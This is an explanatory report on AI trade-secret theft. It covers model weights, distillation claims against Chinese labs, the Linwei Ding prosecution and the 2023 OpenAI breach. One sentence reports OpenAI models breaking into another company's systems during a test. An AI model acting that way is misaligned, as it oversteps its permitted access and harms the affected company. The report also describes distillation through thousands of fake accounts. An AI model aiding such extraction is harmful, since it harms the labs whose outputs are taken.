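# AI trade-secret theft, breaches and distillation claims, and their effect on talk of a US–China AI race

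## What AI companies hold that can be taken, and what calling AI a race means

AI trade-secret theft is the taking of confidential knowledge or files from a company that develops artificial intelligence. Since 2023, Americans have discussed it mostly in connection with China. The usual victims are frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Three episodes come up repeatedly. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, stole thousands of pages of confidential files. American companies, later joined by the US government, accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

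People cite these episodes to argue that Washington should punish the Chinese companies, that American labs need better security, that American AI development should speed up, or that it should slow down. Judging any of these conclusions first requires distinguishing the different losses that "they stole our AI" can describe and the several claims that the word "race" covers.

### What a frontier lab can lose

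A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, describes them as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now heads a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in her 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the file for a leading model takes up several terabytes, which makes it awkward but possible to steal. She ranks weights as the labs' crown jewels. A thief who gets them can run and modify the model without the expert team, months of research and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. The thief still needs computers to run it, and has only one model, which will become outdated as others improve.

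Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to design and train a model well. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, sorts them by the stage at which developers use them. Some improve the main training run, such as a new way of cleaning data. Others improve a model after that run, usually at low cost, or make it faster and more capable once customers are using it. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, or roughly a threefold gain each year. At that rate, a rival that had made no improvements of its own but acquired a year of another developer's could reach a given level of performance with about a third of the computing power.

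A secret like this may be only a sentence or two long. Toner notes that researchers who change employers often carry such secrets in their heads. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to the design of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some secrets more valuable than any single model because a developer can apply them to successive generations of models. But a training recipe is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, so a stolen one could matter a great deal to a large technology company and hardly at all to a small start-up.

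Companies that build their own hardware, as Google does, also hold designs of chips and data centres. Toner points out that chip designs are of limited use to a thief without access to a leading-edge factory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC runs most of those. Knowledge of how to make thousands of chips work together is probably more useful to a thief, because a rival could adapt some of it to chips it already owns. Ding's files included both kinds of information. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that prosecutors said he took information on the hardware and the software platform that Google's data centres use to train large models. Some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft.

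A model's outputs show its behaviour, and the labs sell those outputs. Anyone with an account can collect them, and a competitor can use them to train its own model, a practice called distillation. Toner is firm that nobody can take a whole model this way. Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of building its own model, but the public evidence does not show how much this has helped Chinese companies.

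Toner also lists training datasets, the text and worked examples a model learns from, as worth stealing in their own right. Labs buy some of this material from outside suppliers, so someone can steal it without accessing the lab's own systems.

### Four ways of losing it

Headlines tend to lump together the different ways of taking from AI companies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) and Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) both concern distillation, which doesn't require access to confidential files. A hypothetical lab, Larkfield, can show why the wording matters. It has a prized method for training models to write software.

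Insider theft happens when someone with legitimate access takes confidential material for their own use or another's. A Larkfield engineer, whose job includes reading the training code, copies it to a private account and a month later shows it to investors in a new company. If the managers call this a hack, they will look for a flaw in the network, even though the firewall worked and the weakness was how much one trusted employee could copy unnoticed.

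A breach is unauthorized entry into a computer system, regardless of what the intruder takes. Suppose a stranger tricks a Larkfield contractor into giving up a password and spends a weekend reading the staff chat. That is a breach even if the chat contained only small talk. To find out what Larkfield lost, someone has to establish what the stranger read or copied.

A leak is the release of confidential material by mistake or by someone who had legitimate access. For example, a Larkfield employee accidentally uploads a folder of code, including a password to unreleased models, to a public website. There may be no thief, and the people who find the folder could be anywhere. An employee who deliberately gives the folder to a newspaper has also leaked it. This is close to insider theft, but an insider thief takes the material to use it rather than release it.

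In the distillation case, a competitor opens two thousand Larkfield accounts under false names, pays the bills, asks three million programming questions and trains its own model on the answers. Larkfield's code and weights never leave the company's servers. The competitor has broken the terms of service, but whether it has stolen a trade secret is much less clear. Even Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions on the companies involved, treats the trade-secret question as a novel legal one.

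None of these words establishes attribution, meaning who carried out an act and on whose behalf. The hacker who got into OpenAI's messages had no known ties to a foreign government, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*. Ding, a Chinese national, began stealing while a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him, but the judge in his case found too little evidence that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

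### What people mean by a race

Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between countries in which coming first decides the outcome. People who talk this way usually mean that rivals are close, that coming first is decisive, and that one should therefore go faster, though a person can hold any of these claims without the others.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the leading American models by an average of seven months since 2023. Yusuf Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, cited the figure in testimony to a House committee on China. Just Security cites the same seven-month gap and says American computing power helps sustain it. People can therefore use the same figure to argue that China is close behind or that it is still behind, depending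 largely on how long they think seven months is.

That in turn depends on whether coming first is decisive. A seven-month lead could decide the outcome if the first country to reach some threshold gains an advantage that nobody can later close, but it would bring only a temporary benefit if the prize is a year of good sales. The usual argument that coming first is decisive is that AI could do AI research, so better models would speed up the development of still better ones and a small lead would widen by itself. Toner reports that many AI researchers and chief executives consider such a feedback loop possible. Toner adds that it is also central to some experts' worst fears of catastrophe, so the premise that makes coming first look so valuable also makes rushing to get there look dangerous.

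The advice to go faster doesn't follow from the other two claims alone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that the labs were already developing the key secrets of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human experts across most fields). Aschenbrenner expected those secrets to matter more, within a few years, than a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger. This is a very strong form of race framing, but Aschenbrenner uses it in that passage to argue that labs should lock up their secrets. Someone with the same beliefs might prefer to deny the rival chips or seek an agreement with it. Someone who thinks first place is decisive and the American lead is comfortable could argue that the lead leaves room for caution. Many people also want faster AI for medicine or profit, and would want it even if China had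 no AI industry.

Evidence of theft is relevant to the claim that rivals are close, because copying can shorten a lag. But the evidence is ambiguous, since a company that keeps up by copying needs someone ahead of it to copy. It is not directly relevant to whether coming first is decisive.

### Export controls and the Entity List

US chip export controls require sellers to get a government licence before they send the most advanced AI chips to China. The controls are meant to preserve an American lead in computing power. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent. The rules change often. In January 2026, the Trump administration introduced case-by-case review of licence applications to sell two powerful chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, to Chinese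 commercial buyers. Such applications had previously faced a presumption of refusal.

The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Officials can add an organisation if specific facts give them reasonable cause to believe that it threatens US national security or foreign policy interests. In January 2025 they added Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now known as Z.ai, for helping to modernise China's military. Being listed does not by itself stop a company from using American chips through cloud intermediaries or data centres in other countries.

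### The main incidents, 2023 to 2026

How well established an incident is depends largely on whether anyone has had to prove it in court. Of the main cases, only Ding's has reached a jury. Jurors convicted him of economic espionage and theft in January 2026, but the judge threw out the espionage counts in August, and he is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. An untested criminal charge, such as the one described in Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*, is weaker evidence. That case goes to trial on 20 January 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*. A company's complaint against a former employee, such as the one Stanciuc (2026) describes in *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*, is one side of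 a dispute.

The distillation accusations overlap, so counting each one as a separate theft would overstate the total. Anthropic's complaint of February 2026 and the advisory from three US agencies in September both name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, for instance. China's Commerce Ministry flatly denied the accusation made in July and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In September the ministry called the American claims groundless and a sign of "anxiety and double standards", as KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reported.

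| Date | What was taken | By whom | How well established |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Thousands of pages on Google's AI chips, data-centre hardware and software | Linwei Ding, then a Google engineer | Jury verdict on seven theft counts stands, with an appeal under way; judge threw out seven espionage counts, Reuters reported |
| 2023 | Details of how OpenAI designs its models, from internal messages | A hacker with no known ties to a foreign government | Press report of 2024, which Toner repeated to the Senate |
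| 2024 | Large volumes of data through OpenAI's paid interface | People with alleged links to DeepSeek | Observation by Microsoft researchers, according to Just Security; no court has tested it |
| January 2025 | Possible access to DeepSeek's own databases | Security researchers found the way in | AI Frontiers reports a weakness, not a theft |
| July 2025 | Access to at least 52 internal models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company | A US government staffer, by accident | AI Frontiers reports a leak, not a theft |
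| February 2026 (accusation) | Over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude, through more than 24,000 accounts | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to Anthropic | Company's accusation; Toner sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models |
| April 2026 | Four terabytes of data from Mercor, a supplier of training data | Hackers | Toner described it to the Senate about two weeks later |
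| April 2026 (accusation) | Capabilities of American models, through proxy accounts | Mostly China-based actors, according to the White House | Government memo, as Axios reported |
| July 2026 (accusation) | Outputs of leading American models, for use in the model Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, according to US accusers | Accusation; Chinese denial in CSET's translation |
| September 2026 (accusation) | Billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from exchanges with American models since 2024 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, "likely with Chinese government awareness" | Joint advisory of three US agencies, as Defense One reported; Chinese denial in KLKN-TV's report |
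| October 2026 (accusation) | More than 100 files on an unreleased OpenAI device | A former employee who returned to Apple, according to OpenAI | Company's allegation, as Stanciuc reported |
| October 2026 (charge) | Confidential talk in an OpenAI executive meeting room, the alleged target of a hidden recorder | A former OpenAI engineer, according to prosecutors | Criminal charge, as Law360 reported; no verdict yet |

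## Trade-secret theft and economic espionage: the case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding was convicted of both trade-secret theft and economic espionage over the same copied Google files, but only the theft convictions survived. The two crimes differ mainly in whom the thief intends to benefit, and the evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government dated from months after he had stopped copying files.

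### Two crimes and the element that separates them

A trade secret, in US law, is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Section 1832 of Title 18 of the US Code makes stealing one a crime, and Section 1831 makes it a more serious crime when a foreign state stands to benefit. The charges in the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) closely follow the two sections. Both sections cover taking or copying a secret, and receiving or possessing one knowing it was stolen, but they differ in what prosecutors must prove about the defendant's state of mind.

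| | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) | Economic espionage (§ 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Knowingly taking, copying, receiving or possessing a trade secret without authorisation | The same |
| Who gains | Anyone other than the owner, and the gain must be economic | A foreign government, its agent or its "instrumentality"; the gain can be of any kind |
| State of mind about that gain | Intent | Intent or knowledge |
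| Injury to the owner | The thief must know of it or intend it | Not an element |
| Link to commerce | The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Not an element |
| Maximum penalty per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

An instrumentality is, roughly, a body that the foreign government controls, so a private company does not qualify merely because it is Chinese. An engineer who steals his employer's trade secrets to enrich his own start-up in Shanghai has therefore committed trade-secret theft, but he has committed economic espionage only if he also intends or knows that the theft will benefit the state. Neither crime requires him to use the secret or pass it on.

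### What he copied, and how much

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its data centres, particularly software for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that many companies use to train AI. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents. According to prosecutors, he copied them from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those to a personal cloud account.

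The trial, which The Wire China (2026) attended, showed why nobody noticed. A member of Google's security team testified that the pasting removed details, such as a document's author and original folder, that the company's monitoring software used to flag confidential material.

Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories, none of which covers model weights. Three concern the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip that Google designed for AI. They cover the internal specifications of its main components, the design and performance of the chips and the systems Google builds from them, and the software that distributes work among them. Two more cover the machines and software that Google built around the GPUs it buys from another company. The last two cover a chip component and the software for the SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between machines.

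News reports give very different totals for the theft, mostly because they count different things. The largest figure, 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, is the government's count of everything Ding uploaded between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reports that the case focused on 105 of those documents, which the government said contained trade secrets. According to The Wire China, they ran to 2,425 pages, which explains the "more than two thousand pages" in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*. The alleged secrets therefore made up about a twelfth of the documents and a sixth of the pages.

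Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets for Chinese tech* (2025), drawing on the 2024 indictment, gives an earlier count of the same uploads, "more than 500 files". Prosecutors had raised the count to more than 1,000 by February 2025.

### From Rongshu to Zhisuan

Ding had been in touch with a recruiter in China since 2020. In April 2022 the recruiter introduced him to Yuan Ye, chairman of Rongshu Lianzhi, a young Beijing technology company. The two spoke in May, the month of the first upload. In June Yuan offered to make Ding chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, and Ding accepted without telling Google. They discussed Google's internal website that August, according to messages from the trial record quoted by The Wire China. In the messages, Yuan asked whether confidentiality requirements applied, and Ding answered that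 after a person left the job, they applied to the documents but not to knowledge.

Ding spent the winter in China, and by February 2023 he and Yuan had a plan to buy many advanced Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer that could train a large language model. They named the project Zhisuan, meaning "smart computing", and in April they took it to three venture capital firms, IDG Capital, Sequoia Capital China and Sinovation Ventures. None invested, and Sinovation wanted a more detailed technical explanation. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that prosecutors later argued Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors asked for technical detail.

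Ding resigned from Rongshu in late April and continued with Zhisuan without Yuan. In May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that trains and funds start-ups. Prosecutors said he set up an email account in the name of a Google vice-president he had never met and used it to give himself a reference. They said he also downloaded voice-changing software the day before a call that MiraclePlus had scheduled with the supposed executive. Whether the call took place is unclear, but MiraclePlus accepted him. Prosecutors say he had founded Zhisuan by May 2023. He incorporated it as Shanghai Zhisuan Technology in October.

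Ding started courting Chinese state bodies only in the autumn of 2023. In early November he met Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, and told the head of MiraclePlus that the group would invest 10 million yuan alongside him. He then met officials at a government-sponsored industrial zone in Chongqing. Zhisuan signed a cooperation agreement with a research institute at Southwest University of Science and Technology. On 24 November he pitched the company to investors in Beijing, promising in his slides to "replicate and upgrade" the computing platform he had worked on at Google. His list of prospective customers included Sugon, a state-owned maker of supercomputers, and a think tank under China's industry ministry.

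In December, Ding applied to a talent plan run by a district of Shanghai. Talent plans are government schemes that offer salaries, research money and other incentives to people who bring expertise from abroad. In his application, he promised to help China build computing infrastructure on par with the international level.

In early December, Google's security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 more files, but they did not suspect the earlier copying. An investigator called him on December 8. Ding was in China, while a colleague scanned his badge at the California office to make it look as though he was there. He told the investigator that he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material. Later that month, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the Google files from his cloud account to his own computer.

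Google discovered Ding's year of uploads only after an outsider told it in late December 2023 about his pitch in Beijing. The company locked his laptop and went to the FBI, whose agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

### Why the espionage charges went to trial

The first indictment, in March 2024, had four counts of theft and none of espionage. In February 2025 prosecutors expanded it to seven counts of each, with one theft charge and one espionage charge for each category of secrets.

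Ding's lawyers asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the case. At a hearing that April, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, as Law360's *USA v. Ding* reported. He nonetheless refused to dismiss it in June 2025. The defence had argued that economic espionage requires a foreign government to sponsor or coordinate the theft, and that Ding had never disclosed the secrets to anyone. Chhabria found neither requirement in the statute. He also read "benefit" to include reputational, strategic and tactical advantages as well as economic ones.

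The remaining question was whether prosecutors had alleged the right kind of intent. They offered three theories. Two relied on China's national AI policy, alleging that Ding knew about it and wanted to help the country meet its goals. Chhabria called it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state rather than himself, by taking an opportunity the state was providing. He was persuaded by the third theory, which relied on an internal Zhisuan memo. According to the government, the memo described the company as marketing itself to public universities and municipal governments, and a plan to serve such bodies directly could amount to an intent to benefit them.

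Chhabria could consistently allow the charges to proceed in 2025 and throw them out in 2026 because the two rulings applied different tests. On a motion to dismiss, a judge asks whether the alleged facts, if true, would amount to the crime, while after a trial the judge asks whether the evidence could satisfy a rational jury beyond reasonable doubt. The weakness that later defeated the charges was already in the indictment, which dates a Zhisuan memo about serving state bodies to 14 December 2023, eight months after the last act of theft it charges.

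### The trial

Ding's trial ran for 11 days in January 2026. Prosecutors said he wanted to be rich and took a shortcut. Their experts testified that the documents would let a competitor skip large parts of designing an AI supercomputer, work that had taken Google more than ten years.

The defence disputed that the documents were trade secrets. More than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them, some carried no confidentiality notice, and patents had already made some of the information public. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that nobody seemed to understand Google's labelling system. Steve Novak, an expert for the defence, found it "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents.

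On intent, the defence presented Ding as an ordinary Silicon Valley employee who was preparing to leave, kept notes on his work and hoped to start a company. Ding had given FBI agents a similar account in January 2024, saying that he took confidential notes only for his career and had not tried to sell anything. Chhabria had ruled that interview inadmissible because the agents did not read Ding his rights.

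On 29 January 2026, the jury found Linwei Ding guilty on all 14 counts after about three hours of deliberation, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported. The Justice Department hailed the verdict as the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. The economic espionage part of the verdict stood for less than seven months.

### Why the judge acquitted him of espionage

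In June Chhabria rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, Law360 reported. On 29 June he upheld the theft convictions. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Section 1832 requires only that, since the beneficiary can be anyone except the owner. The finding did not help prosecutors on the espionage counts, because neither Ding nor Zhisuan was the Chinese government.

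At hearings in May and June, before ruling on those counts in August, Chhabria reasoned that a person commits economic espionage only if, at the time of the theft, they intend or know that it will benefit a foreign government. On that reasoning, someone who steals a file for himself and thinks of selling it to a foreign government six months later has not committed economic espionage by stealing it.

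Chhabria then considered when the theft took place. Every count in the indictment ends on 17 April 2023. The government pointed to Ding's download of the files in December 2023, when he was already dealing with state bodies. Chhabria replied that Ding could not steal the files again by moving them from his cloud account to his laptop, because he already had them. Each upload might count as a separate theft because it took new information from Google, but the download took nothing new.

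Prosecutors answered this in two ways. In May one of them called the uploads and the download separate instances of the same crime. In June another described them as parts of a continuing course of conduct, with the same secrets, scheme and goal. Chhabria objected that they had presented neither version to the jury, Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports. Fondo said the government could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences". Those may not have been enough, given Chhabria's doubt that the download was a theft at all. Both statutes also cover possession of a stolen secret, and Ding still possessed the files in December, but the possession charges had the same April end date.

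If the theft ended in April, the government needed evidence of what Ding intended by then. The part of the indictment on his intent to benefit the Chinese state relies on three documents: a presentation of 17 November 2023 that cited national AI policy, the talent-plan application and the memo of 14 December. The earliest dates from seven months after the last charged upload. At the hearings, Chhabria spoke of evidence from September or October, which still leaves a gap of about five months.

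The government answered that Ding's later conduct revealed an earlier plan. Prosecutor Casey Boome said a reasonable jury could find that Ding had formed the plan to work with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022. Boome argued that it would be "remarkable" to hold that no rational juror could believe Ding already had in mind, months earlier, what he later did. Chhabria called the inference "too great a leap".

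Boome had a point that people seldom write down their intentions while stealing and that juries often infer them from later conduct. But that inference is weak here, because there is good evidence of what Ding was doing while he copied the files. He was negotiating a job at a private company and then asking private investors for money. By July 2022, 55 of the 105 documents were in his personal account, before he had gone to work at Rongshu's offices and more than a year before the meetings with Lingang and Chongqing. To convict him of espionage over those files, a jury would have to believe that he already had state customers in mind for a company that did not yet exist.

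The last step in Chhabria's reasoning concerned the autumn of 2023. In the ruling of 20 August, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. The evidence from those months suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". This is a weaker ground for the acquittal than the gap in time. A government that buys a useful supercomputer benefits from it even if the seller only wants money, and Chhabria had accepted in 2025 that a plan to provide services to state bodies could satisfy the statute.

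Ding's clumsiness may also have helped him. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the phrase "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" from the ruling. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that both timing and a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent to benefit a foreign state.

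Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage because he held that no rational jury could have found the required intent beyond reasonable doubt on the evidence before it. He did not find that Ding lacked that intent. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* concludes that the government proved the theft but not the link to a state.

### What prosecutors never showed

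Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the files to anybody or opened them after uploading them. Fondo told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. The law did not require prosecutors to prove otherwise, since the theft was complete once Ding had taken the secrets with the necessary intent. But accounts of the case as a transfer of technology to China lack important support, because no evidence showed that the 105 documents reached Rongshu, MiraclePlus, a state-owned company or a Chinese official.

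The closest Ding came to a disclosure was a product demonstration video that he uploaded in August 2023 for his MiraclePlus application. He made it visible to anyone with the link, and activity logs showed that a MiraclePlus executive watched it. Prosecutors said that the video showed Google's product and that Ding had filmed himself explaining it. If they were right, he showed an outsider something of how Google's technology worked, but far less than thousands of pages of specifications would have.

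The government's experts and Novak disagreed about how much the documents would have helped a competitor, and the guilty verdict did not settle the question. To convict, jurors had to find that the information was secret, protected and valuable because it was secret, but not that anyone could build a supercomputer from it. Neither Zhisuan nor any other company is known to have built one from the files, so later events do not resolve the disagreement either.

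### Sentence and appeal

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The maximum was ten years on each of the seven remaining counts. Ding was also fined, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the amount as $2,500, while Business Today (2026) gives it as $25,000. The two agree on the rest of the sentence, so one of them has probably added or dropped a zero. The court's written judgment would show the correct amount.

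Ding's prison term is in line with those for other thefts from Californian technology companies. Anthony Levandowski, who took confidential files from Google's self-driving car programme, received 18 months and a $95,000 fine, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Peter Kisang Kim, an engineer who stole secrets from the chip company Broadcom, received eight months, the department announced. The sentence was much longer in a case involving military technology, where Chenguang Gong received 46 months for taking files on sensors that detect missile launches, according to the department. All three men had pleaded guilty, whereas Ding fought the charges at trial.

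Ding is appealing his conviction, MLex reported in October. The government can also appeal a judge's acquittal after a guilty verdict, because a higher court could restore the verdict without a second trial. To win, the government would have to show that a rational jury could have found the missing intent. The Justice Department had not said whether it would appeal when The Next Web reported on the ruling in August. In October, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google engineer*).

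## An undisclosed breach: the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

Unlike Ding's case, the 2023 breach at OpenAI produced no trial record or count of stolen pages. Most of what the public knows about it comes from a New York Times article of 4 July 2024, which relied on two unnamed people familiar with the incident, and from a few sentences that OpenAI added afterwards. Neither the two sources nor OpenAI connected the intruder with China, although people often cite the breach as a warning about Chinese espionage.

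### What the intruder reached

The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a reprint of the Times article, reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also told the board. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

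OpenAI has confirmed part of the press account. In a statement to Jackson for *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (2024), the company said it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" and had told its board and employees the year before. Toner, who sat on the board at the time, has repeated the press account, which lends it some weight.

The claim that the intruder went no further is harder to assess because it depends on OpenAI's own investigation. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024) calls the breach "relatively insignificant", but adds that readers have to assume it was no worse than the company told its employees. Neither the Times article nor OpenAI's statements explain how the intruder got in, how long the access lasted or how many messages the intruder copied. No further details seem to have been made public, and news reports from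 2025 and 2026 about OpenAI's security cover other events.

The published accounts also do not describe what the messages said. This matters because a staff forum about new technology is a likely place to find algorithmic secrets. Even without accessing the model weights, an intruder could have taken an idea valuable to a rival, or only unfinished guesses.

### Why OpenAI kept quiet

According to the two sources, executives decided against going public because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. That is a good reason not to warn customers, and US state data breach laws generally follow the same logic, requiring companies to notify people whose personal data has been taken. But it is irrelevant to the loss that did occur, which was of OpenAI's own secrets.

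OpenAI could have argued more convincingly that its technology was not yet dangerous enough for the theft to matter much to anyone else. The Times found little evidence in 2024 that AI was a significant national security risk. Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic, told the paper that her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful in someone else's hands, though it might help a bad actor later. If that was true of the models of mid-2024, it was presumably also true of whatever OpenAI's staff were discussing in early 2023. The same argument would have applied to a theft by a foreign government. It would be much harder to make in 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test.

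The executives said they saw no threat to national security because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. That belief would have a solid basis if OpenAI had identified the person and looked into their background, but a weak one if it had merely failed to match the intrusion to a known hacking group. A private individual can also sell what they steal, and Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, told Jackson that both mercenaries and state-backed groups were targeting AI companies.

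Jackson's account suggests that the executives did not tell the FBI. Even if they were right about the intruder, that doesn't explain why, because breaking into a company's computers is a federal crime whoever does it. So is stealing a trade secret for private gain, as Ding's surviving convictions show.

To check OpenAI's judgement, an outsider would need the access logs, the IP addresses the intruder used, any malware left behind and whatever made the company think it was dealing with one person. Probably only OpenAI has this evidence. If it shared the evidence, security firms and intelligence agencies could compare it with other intrusions. A match with a known state group would be strong evidence against the company's view, though finding no match would not prove that view right.

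OpenAI would not have had to publish any of this. It could have hired an outside forensic firm and released the firm's conclusion, though the Times article mentions no such firm. Or it could have gone to the FBI, which can seek court orders for records from internet providers and can draw on cases that no single company sees. By staying silent, OpenAI gave up that outside check while the evidence was fresh.

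In October 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported, OpenAI announced that a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter had posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed malware to OpenAI staff. The malware could have taken screenshots and copied data, but OpenAI said its security controls had stopped the emails from reaching employees' corporate accounts. The company therefore publicised a failed attack that it suspected came from China, after keeping quiet for more than a year about a successful one that it blamed on an individual. There is a good reason to treat the two differently, since other companies can use a warning about an active group. But if labs generally choose what to disclose in this way, China's share of publicly known attacks will be larger than its share of all attacks.

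### Aschenbrenner's memo and his dismissal

News of the breach made some OpenAI employees fear that China or another adversary could steal the company's technology. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, worked on a team that was trying to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. He wrote a memo to the board arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

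The Times article places the breach before the memo, but Aschenbrenner gave a different order in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (transcript in Patel, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*). He said he had first shared the memo with a few colleagues and members of the leadership, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later, he said, "a major security incident" prompted him to send it to a couple of board members.

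Aschenbrenner's account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's dates. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company had dealt with the 2023 breach and informed the board before he joined. If so, the incident a few weeks after his memo must have been a different one. The Times took his remark in the interview as a reference to the forum breach. According to a footnote to the transcript, the passage once linked to the wrong incident, but the footnote doesn't identify the right one. Either someone has the sequence wrong, or OpenAI had another serious security incident that the public knows almost nothing about.

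Aschenbrenner said that the board then pressed the leadership about security, that the leadership was very unhappy with him, and that human resources gave him an official warning. He said someone in human resources told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party. Bourgeois did not address that conversation in the statement to the Times.

The memo, as Aschenbrenner describes it, was about how well OpenAI protected its weights and algorithmic secrets, and a company can improve that protection without treating its Chinese employees as suspects. OpenAI did have reason to be careful about nationality. Federal and California law forbid it to turn people away on that basis, and the Times cited policy researchers who thought that excluding foreign talent could significantly slow American AI.

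OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, reported the dismissal, citing one unnamed person, and said it was unclear what he had leaked. Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, wrote that the alleged leak was to journalists, but Aschenbrenner's account of the accusation involves no journalists. He said he had written a document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI, removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and then shared it with three outside researchers for feedback. When he asked what in it was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He did not consider this secret because the company had already announced a four-year planning horizon.

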